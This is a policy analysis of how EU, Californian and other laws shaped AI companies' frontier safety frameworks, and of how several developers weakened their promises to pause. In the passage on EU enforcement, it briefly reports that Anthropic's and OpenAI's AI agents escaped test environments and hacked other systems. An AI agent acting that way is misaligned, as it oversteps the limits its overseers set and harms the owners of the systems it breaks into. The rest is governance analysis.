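Companies may have written and improved their frameworks mainly because governments asked or required them to, and the originators' example may have added little. The Seoul commitments were only a request. The first legal requirements for anything like a safety framework took effect in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026.

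If legal duties drove the spread, companies should have published or rewritten their frameworks around when those duties began, and companies the laws didn't cover should have done less.

### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such risk. The Act describes developers' duties broadly, so the code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, gives them a detailed way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must obey the Act whether or not they sign.

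The code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires signatories with such models to write a framework covering at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the company must set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached, and describe the safeguards each tier would require. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far. It may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, after allowing a safety margin.

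Before releasing a model, the company must normally send a report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these rules. The report must justify the decision to release and describe the test results. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials don't have to rely only on the company's summary.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code and one, xAI, that has signed only the safety chapter. Nine of the twenty Seoul signatories are among these 22 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

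Meta declined to sign the EU code of practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), but the AI Act still applies to it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that hasn't signed must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Refusing to sign therefore doesn't free Meta from the code's influence.

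### What the public doesn't see

Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it. They can leave sensitive commercial information out of any summary they publish, and they don't have to publish one if all their models are at least as safe as models that meet the code's standard for comparison.

IBM and Mistral both signed the safety chapter without publishing a framework. If either company has released a model with systemic risk since August 2025, the AI Office should have that company's framework, even though no public list includes it. For models released before that date, the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives a compliance deadline of August 2027.

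### California's law and who escapes it

California's SB 53 requires a "large frontier developer" to write a framework, publish it, put it into practice and comply with it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

A developer is large if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, lists ten subjects a large developer's framework must address. They include capability thresholds, security for unreleased weights, outside assessment and risks from the company's own use of its models. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the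 new version and its reasons within 30 days. Frontier developers with less revenue must publish only basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses.

The law does not specify how strict thresholds or how thorough tests must be. According to the committee, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A large developer could comply by writing weak rules and following them.

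It is hard to tell which companies California's law covers, because developers rarely disclose how much computing power they used. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that it covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but also claims that no existing model has passed 10^26 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contradicts that claim. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, it counted three models above the limit as of May 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more fell between the European threshold of 10^25 and California's 10^26, so the European threshold covered roughly six times as many models.

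The table shows how the two sets of rules apply to companies other than the originators.

| Company | Covered by California's law? | Signed the EU safety chapter? | Public framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes, on CSIS's count | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes, according to Brookings | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes, according to Brookings | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Enough revenue, computing power unconfirmed | Yes | Yes |
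| Nvidia | Enough revenue, computing power unconfirmed | No | Yes |
| IBM | Enough revenue, computing power unconfirmed | Yes | No |
| Samsung Electronics | Enough revenue, computing power unconfirmed | No | No |
| Cohere | No model known to exceed the limit | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No model known to exceed the limit | Yes | No |
| G42, Magic, Naver | No model known to exceed the limit | No | Yes |
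| DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI | No model known to exceed the limit | No | No |

The companies that California's law most clearly covers had all published safety frameworks before the law existed. Developers without a framework, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, seem not to be covered. They may have trained larger models since May 2026, but such a developer could stay below the law's compute threshold indefinitely if it builds capable models with little compute.

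### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's legislators tried to close this gap. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act also covered cheaper models trained on the outputs of larger ones, probably because of DeepSeek. The final version dropped that provision and adopted California's limits. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

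Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. This requirement goes beyond what the originators do voluntarily.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life. They must report to the science ministry but do not have to publish a framework. As in Europe, a South Korean developer such as Samsung could do safety work that would not appear in any count based on public documents.

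### What the dates show

All twelve companies published their first frameworks before any of these duties applied, most of them around the Seoul deadline. By Zhu's count, no other company had published one by September 2026, thirteen months after the European duties began and eight months after California's.

The government request at Seoul explains the cluster in February much better than the coming European law does. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so by the Paris summit the companies knew that European duties would apply within six months, and they may have been preparing for them. But a company preparing only for those duties had good reason to wait for the final code, which was not finished until July 2025.

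Later revisions fit the legal explanation better. The dates in this table come mainly from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), METR's *Published company policies* and the companies' own documents.

| Date | New text | Nearby event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | No new duty |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | No new duty |
| 14 July 2025 | Meta, version 1.1 | Four days after the EU published its code |
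| 20 August 2025 | xAI, final version | 18 days after EU duties began |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A week before California's governor signed SB 53 |
| 19 December 2025 | Anthropic, separate compliance framework | 13 days before SB 53 took effect |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI, renamed framework | Two days before SB 53 took effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No new duty in California or the EU |
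| April 2026 | Meta, new framework | Launch of Muse Spark |
| June 2026 | xAI, rewritten framework | About two months before EU enforcement began |

The dates alone can be misleading because there were so many legal milestones. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the EU published its code, began applying its duties and gained enforcement powers, and California signed its law and brought it into force. A revision published on a random day in that period would have had about an even chance of falling within 30 days of one of these five events.

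The wording of the revisions is better evidence. xAI tied its last two versions to California's law and then to the EU code, and Anthropic wrote its compliance framework specifically for SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major developer to detail how it would comply. No comparable statement links Meta's July 2025 revision or Google DeepMind's September revision to a law.

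The originators also revised their frameworks without being legally required to. Anthropic issued three new versions between October 2024 and May 2025. OpenAI's second version appeared in April 2025, and Zhu had found no third by September 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) nevertheless lists OpenAI among five companies that published or updated "fuller frameworks" as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI may have issued a separate compliance document, as Anthropic did.

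### Covered and uncovered companies

California's law probably covers six of the twelve developers with frameworks: xAI and the five companies Brookings names. All six have issued at least one new labelled version of their framework. Of the other six, Naver has done so, but Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia have not. If coverage made no difference, the chance that all six covered companies would be among the seven that updated would be about one in 132.

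Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the law may not be the cause. It covers companies with large revenues and very large models, and those companies have other reasons to revise their frameworks. Their models reach dangerous abilities sooner, and they have more staff to rewrite policies. OpenAI's only labelled revision came before any legal duty applied, so the law can't explain every revision even within the covered group.

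Naver could be an exception or another case of legal influence. A December 2025 list from METR shows no update to Naver's framework, which suggests that the second version appeared in 2026, the year South Korea's law took effect. But the list also omits Meta's July 2025 revision, so it may have missed an earlier update by Naver. Cohere is just as hard to interpret, because it signed the EU code and might have sent the AI Office a revised framework without publishing it.

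Nvidia could provide a clearer test. METR found no capability thresholds in Nvidia's framework, and California's law requires covered companies to describe them. If Nvidia trained a model above the law's limit and then published thresholds, the law would be the most likely reason.

### Laws built on company practice

Even a framework rewritten to satisfy a law may owe its contents to the companies that wrote the first frameworks, because legislators based the laws partly on what those companies already did. Anthropic published its first framework two years before California passed SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since the law would make its rivals take on costs that it already bore. But Brookings also concluded that much of the law codifies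 practices that major companies "already claim to follow".

Legislators also removed stricter provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that they dropped independent audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. In 2024 the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. CSIS found the same pattern across several states, where modest bills that "mirror industrial practice" became law and the most demanding ones failed.

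The nine elements that METR found in the originators' frameworks show how much each set of rules took up.

| Element of the originators' frameworks | EU code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Required | Must describe |
| Safeguards on released models | Required | Must describe |
| Security for model weights | Required | Must describe |
| Accountability | Required | Must describe |
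| Updating the framework | Required | Required |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Required | Partly, through reports at release |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Required | Must describe how test results inform the decision |
| Conditions for halting development | Required | Not required |
| Full capability elicitation | Required | Not required |

The EU code contains all nine elements. California's law leaves out a condition for halting development and full elicitation of model capabilities, the two elements that later adopters most often omitted. The California law therefore made compulsory much of what had already spread, while the EU code also covers practices that had not.

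xAI illustrates the difference, since it added a condition for halting development only when it rewrote its framework around the EU code. It had been able to read the originators' commitments since 2023 without adopting one on this point, so the code probably succeeded where example alone had failed. The effect was limited, because xAI removed its numerical limits in the same rewrite, although the code calls for measurable tiers.

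SB 53 may also have led xAI to cite the Frontier Model Forum's work. The law requires companies to describe how they use national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". xAI's December text cites an American government standard, an ISO standard and the Forum's best practices, matching those categories in the same order. xAI dropped the Forum citation when it turned to the EU code, so the citation seems more like a response to the law than a sign that xAI had adopted the Forum's methods.

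Industry example will continue to matter under the EU code. The code defines "best practice" by what the developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks, and it often expects companies to go beyond that. If OpenAI develops a better test and its peers accept it, the AI Office has grounds to expect something similar from xAI.

In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared several companies' public frameworks with the EU code and, according to CSIS, found a great deal of alignment. This supports the view that the code and the companies share ideas, but comparing the texts can't show where those ideas appeared first. Developers also commented on the code while independent experts were drafting it.

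CSIS calls the process "coevolution" because many of the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped shape the rules in different places. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then helped lead work on the EU's safety chapter. The dates show that industry and law influenced each other. Anthropic had a framework before laws required one, while the threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's executive order on AI. xAI added harmful manipulation to its framework only when it adopted the EU's terms.

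Governments have also spread testing without passing a law. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The center already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft and xAI thus accepted a practice that the originators had started. They did so at the government's request, after Anthropic had shown why testing might be needed.

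### Whether the duties have force

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said that the law makes companies' voluntary commitments legally enforceable, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. Whether a commitment becomes enforceable depends on which document a company uses to comply. Anthropic wrote that its new framework would cover SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The law may therefore not require Anthropic to keep a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, though its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply.

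California also has no routine way to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the attorney general will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. No company is publicly known to have been penalized under the law. The state must begin publishing summaries of safety incidents by January 2027, but the summaries won't identify the companies involved.

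The EU can impose much larger fines, of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, and the Commission had promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. On 4 December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

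The first known targets are therefore two originators, which are under investigation for what their agents did, not for lacking a framework. Investigations could lead both companies to contain their agents better. But other developers could conclude that disclosing an incident leads to trouble with regulators, unless regulators are equally willing to pursue companies that disclose little.

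## Whether weaker commitments spread as well

Companies can also copy weaker commitments from one another. The Future of Life Institute found that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn their promises to pause unilaterally.

### How the promises changed

Exceptions for reckless rivals are as old as the frameworks, since METR's 2023 proposal included one. Anthropic later adopted a version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes Anthropic as writing that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it lowered them, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception probably dates from October 2024, because Anthropic's change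 log doesn't list it as an addition in the next two versions.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a section on "marginal risk" to the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are. The clause still drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

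Google DeepMind changed its framework in September 2025, with version 3.0. SaferAI's researchers found that the new text, unlike version 2.0, allowed "marginal risk increases relative to competitors" to justify deployment. Google DeepMind also made one threshold vaguer by replacing its example of dangerous acceleration, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, with a reference to "historical rates". Version 3.1, from April 2026, allows external release "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". That is still a condition for release, but one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier commitments to pause.

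Version 3.1 also tightened some rules by adding a lower tier of capability levels, for significant but less severe harm, and a higher security standard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the new version an improvement overall but found its new section on governance thin.

Anthropic made the largest change. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

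The difference is clearest for AI that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong case that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious research projects on security, closer monitoring of its own development work and published reports on the results, but it does not promise to wait until it can make that case.

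For these highly capable models, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is level with its rivals and one of them is careless. In April 2026 the company added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes that revision as mostly a clarification.

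Meta replaced its framework in the same month. The new framework lets the company revisit its safeguards from time to time, for example as "industry practices evolve". This clause is much vaguer than OpenAI's, and Meta could use it to strengthen safeguards as well as relax them. Once staff have assessed the remaining risk, Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers considered the new framework a retreat from Meta's earlier commitment to pause.

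The Seoul commitments, which all four companies signed, contain no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. A company could try to build one into its thresholds, because the text lets signatories define them using "other relevant risk factors". But a signatory that released a model despite intolerable risk because a competitor had done the same would be breaking the pledge.

### Two promises and one laggard

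A promise that depends on rivals can work well between two careful companies. Suppose firms A and B each have a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. Each promises to block dangerous biology questions as long as every other firm with such a model does so. A firm loses customers by blocking only when a rival doesn't block, because researchers whose legitimate questions are blocked then switch to the rival. If A stopped blocking, B would stop too and A would gain nothing, so both keep their safeguards.

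Firm C then releases an equally capable model that blocks nothing. The conditions in A's and B's promises no longer hold, so both firms may drop their safeguards. If they do, all three models will be unprotected without any firm having broken a commitment, because C never made one.

OpenAI's conditions would limit how far a company could lower its protections. Suppose companies A and B protect their models at level 8 on a ten-point scale and company C at level 2. A rule requiring A to stay more protective than C would let A drop to level 3, but no lower. The requirement not to increase overall risk could be stricter, depending on the danger.

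If C's model is freely available and just as capable, a would-be poisoner can use it instead, and A's safeguards may prevent little harm. The argument is weaker if C's model is less capable or harder to obtain. The argument fails for loss of control, because a careless developer's system does not make another system safer. If each poorly controlled system had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, having three such systems instead of one would raise the total chance from 1% to about 3%. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all its tracked categories, including AI that improves itself.

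Anthropic's second promise requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors, so C could defeat it just by being secretive, even if its safeguards were excellent. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, welcomes the openness of such conditional rules but calls Anthropic's earlier exception a "relaxation of commitments". Mengesha treats the ability to withstand AI failures as a public good. Everyone benefits from it, but the company that slows down bears the burden, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Mengesha also cites experiments based on climate negotiations, in which cooperation collapsed when players didn't know how much damage would trigger a catastrophe, even among those who wanted to cooperate. AI companies also don't know exactly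 where their danger points lie.

Mengesha proposes that companies file plans describing what they would do in particular emergencies with a public authority, and possibly put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. In the example, A and B would then know each other's planned response before C released its model, and they could lose money if they dropped their safeguards.

### Whether the companies copied one another

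The order of the changes doesn't fit a simple story in which one leader retreated and the rest followed.

| Date | Framework | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (probable) | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Anthropic may lower safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without them |
| February 2025 | Meta, first framework | A threshold covers only harm that Meta's model would "uniquely enable" |
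| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | OpenAI may lower safeguards, under several conditions |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | A small added risk relative to competitors can help justify release |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Anthropic promises to delay only if it leads or if all relevant rivals are careful |
| April 2026 | Meta, new framework | Meta may re-evaluate safeguards as industry practices change |

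Meta was a later adopter, but it used a relative standard two months before OpenAI did. Under that standard, Meta's model would not "uniquely enable" an attack that another company's model already made possible.

OpenAI is the most likely to have borrowed its clause. Like Anthropic's earlier exception, the clause permits weaker safeguards after a rival's lapse and requires the company to acknowledge this publicly. OpenAI's framework also cites Anthropic's and Meta's, according to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI credited Meta with informing its criteria for choosing risks, so its staff had clearly studied a rival's text. Still, the two exceptions are worded differently, and they share nothing as distinctive as the pair of numbers that Naver shares with Google DeepMind.

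The companies' stated reasons are consistent with independent decisions. OpenAI wrote that a rival's unsafe release could limit how much its own safeguards reduce risk. Anthropic described a "collective action problem", in which the danger depends on what several developers do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had similar concerns. Companies facing the same competition could reach this conclusion separately, and all of them could have read METR's 2023 proposal.

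Google DeepMind (2025) said its revision sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, and Meta said its revision strengthened how it makes deployment decisions. Neither explanation suggests that the company was copying another company's decision to weaken its commitments.

Competitor clauses show little sign of having spread further. SaferAI cites Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that measure risk against competitors or tie safeguards to competitors' conduct. It cites neither the Frontier Model Forum members Amazon and Microsoft nor the non-members xAI and G42, though its list may be incomplete. Amazon and G42 have not issued a second labelled version of their safety frameworks, so they have had little opportunity to add such a clause.

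Amazon's and Microsoft's moving baselines can have a similar effect without a clause like OpenAI's, because a careless rival's release makes their thresholds harder to reach. But both companies chose those baselines in their first frameworks, before OpenAI published its clause.

xAI weakened several commitments in other ways. It also allowed in its August 2025 framework that the benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks shown by a particular test. That exception depends on xAI's own view of the benefits and doesn't require a rival to have done anything. In June 2026, after all the changes in the table, xAI moved in the opposite direction on pausing by adding its first condition for halting development.

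### What OpenAI's framework guarantees

Coggins and colleagues examined what OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires anyone to do. They classified passages about OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board by whether the text allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. The method comes from the study of design, where it sorts an object's effects on its users by strength. They also compared the risks in the framework with 24 categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,600 risks described in earlier research.

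They concluded that the framework guarantees no specific practice for reducing risk. It requests evaluations in only three of the 24 categories and requires none. It encourages the release of models whose capabilities for severe harm OpenAI used to call "Medium". The chief executive or a designee can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without consulting it.

The first two findings are less damaging than they sound. The 24 categories include unfair discrimination, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems, which a framework for sudden, severe harm was never meant to cover. The complaint about "Medium" models is also overstated. OpenAI dropped that label because it had played no part in its decisions, and every framework with thresholds allows the release of models that fall below them. Coggins and colleagues also conclude that the framework is only a PDF file, which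 is true of every voluntary framework almost by definition.

OpenAI writes that a model with High capabilities "must" have sufficient safeguards before release, but it lets the chief executive alone decide whether they are sufficient. The board can reverse that decision, and SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight, the joint highest score of any company. However, the framework doesn't require the board to intervene.

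A company can therefore copy a leader's framework faithfully and still adopt it only in name. If it reproduced OpenAI's text word for word, its framework would have all nine of METR's common elements, but its chief executive could overrule every safety recommendation without breaking the framework's rules. OpenAI at least employs people to run the tests and write the recommendations, and copying the text would not give the other company such staff.

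Relative standards are especially convenient for followers, because a company a year behind the first developer of a dangerous ability can usually point to an earlier model that has it. If the follower copied Meta's original threshold, it could argue that each new model enables nothing unique, and so never reach the threshold.

### The defence and the reviewers' answer

Anthropic's main defence is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it conceded "has not yet arisen".

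Anthropic also argues for promising only what it can deliver. Its plans now include only what it expects to do whatever its competitors do. It puts more ambitious goals in a public roadmap and will grade itself against them. In return, it must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, have an independent reviewer comment on it publicly. SaferAI's researchers noted that Anthropic explained its change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind weakened commitments without clear justification.

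This defence has some merit, because a promise that a company would break under pressure gives the public false comfort. Anthropic also acted more cautiously than its new policy required when it restricted Mythos less than two months after dropping the unilateral pause. But Anthropic overstates how rigid the old policy was. It describes its earlier commitment as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", although the previous version let it lower its safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly. Anthropic was therefore choosing between a firm rule with an exception and a policy in which continuing, rather than pausing, is the default.

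The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unconvinced and called the retreats a "moving goalpost". One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They thought that rules that relax when competitors are careless encourage a race to the bottom. The institute urged Anthropic to restore its commitment, although the panel still gave the company's framework a B-, the highest grade of the nine. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the findings suggested that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

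The reviewer's charge against Anthropic overstates its causal influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had loosened their frameworks months before Anthropic released version 3.0 of its own. Meta published its new framework only six weeks after version 3.0, probably too soon for Anthropic's example to have shaped much of the text. The charge is more persuasive about credibility, because Anthropic had published the first framework and made the best-known promise to pause. After it withdrew that promise, other companies could say that even the most safety-minded developer considered such a commitment unworkable.

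In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that all of this support depended on several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that each could verify. The companies had not defined what would start or end such a pause, and none had committed to pausing first.
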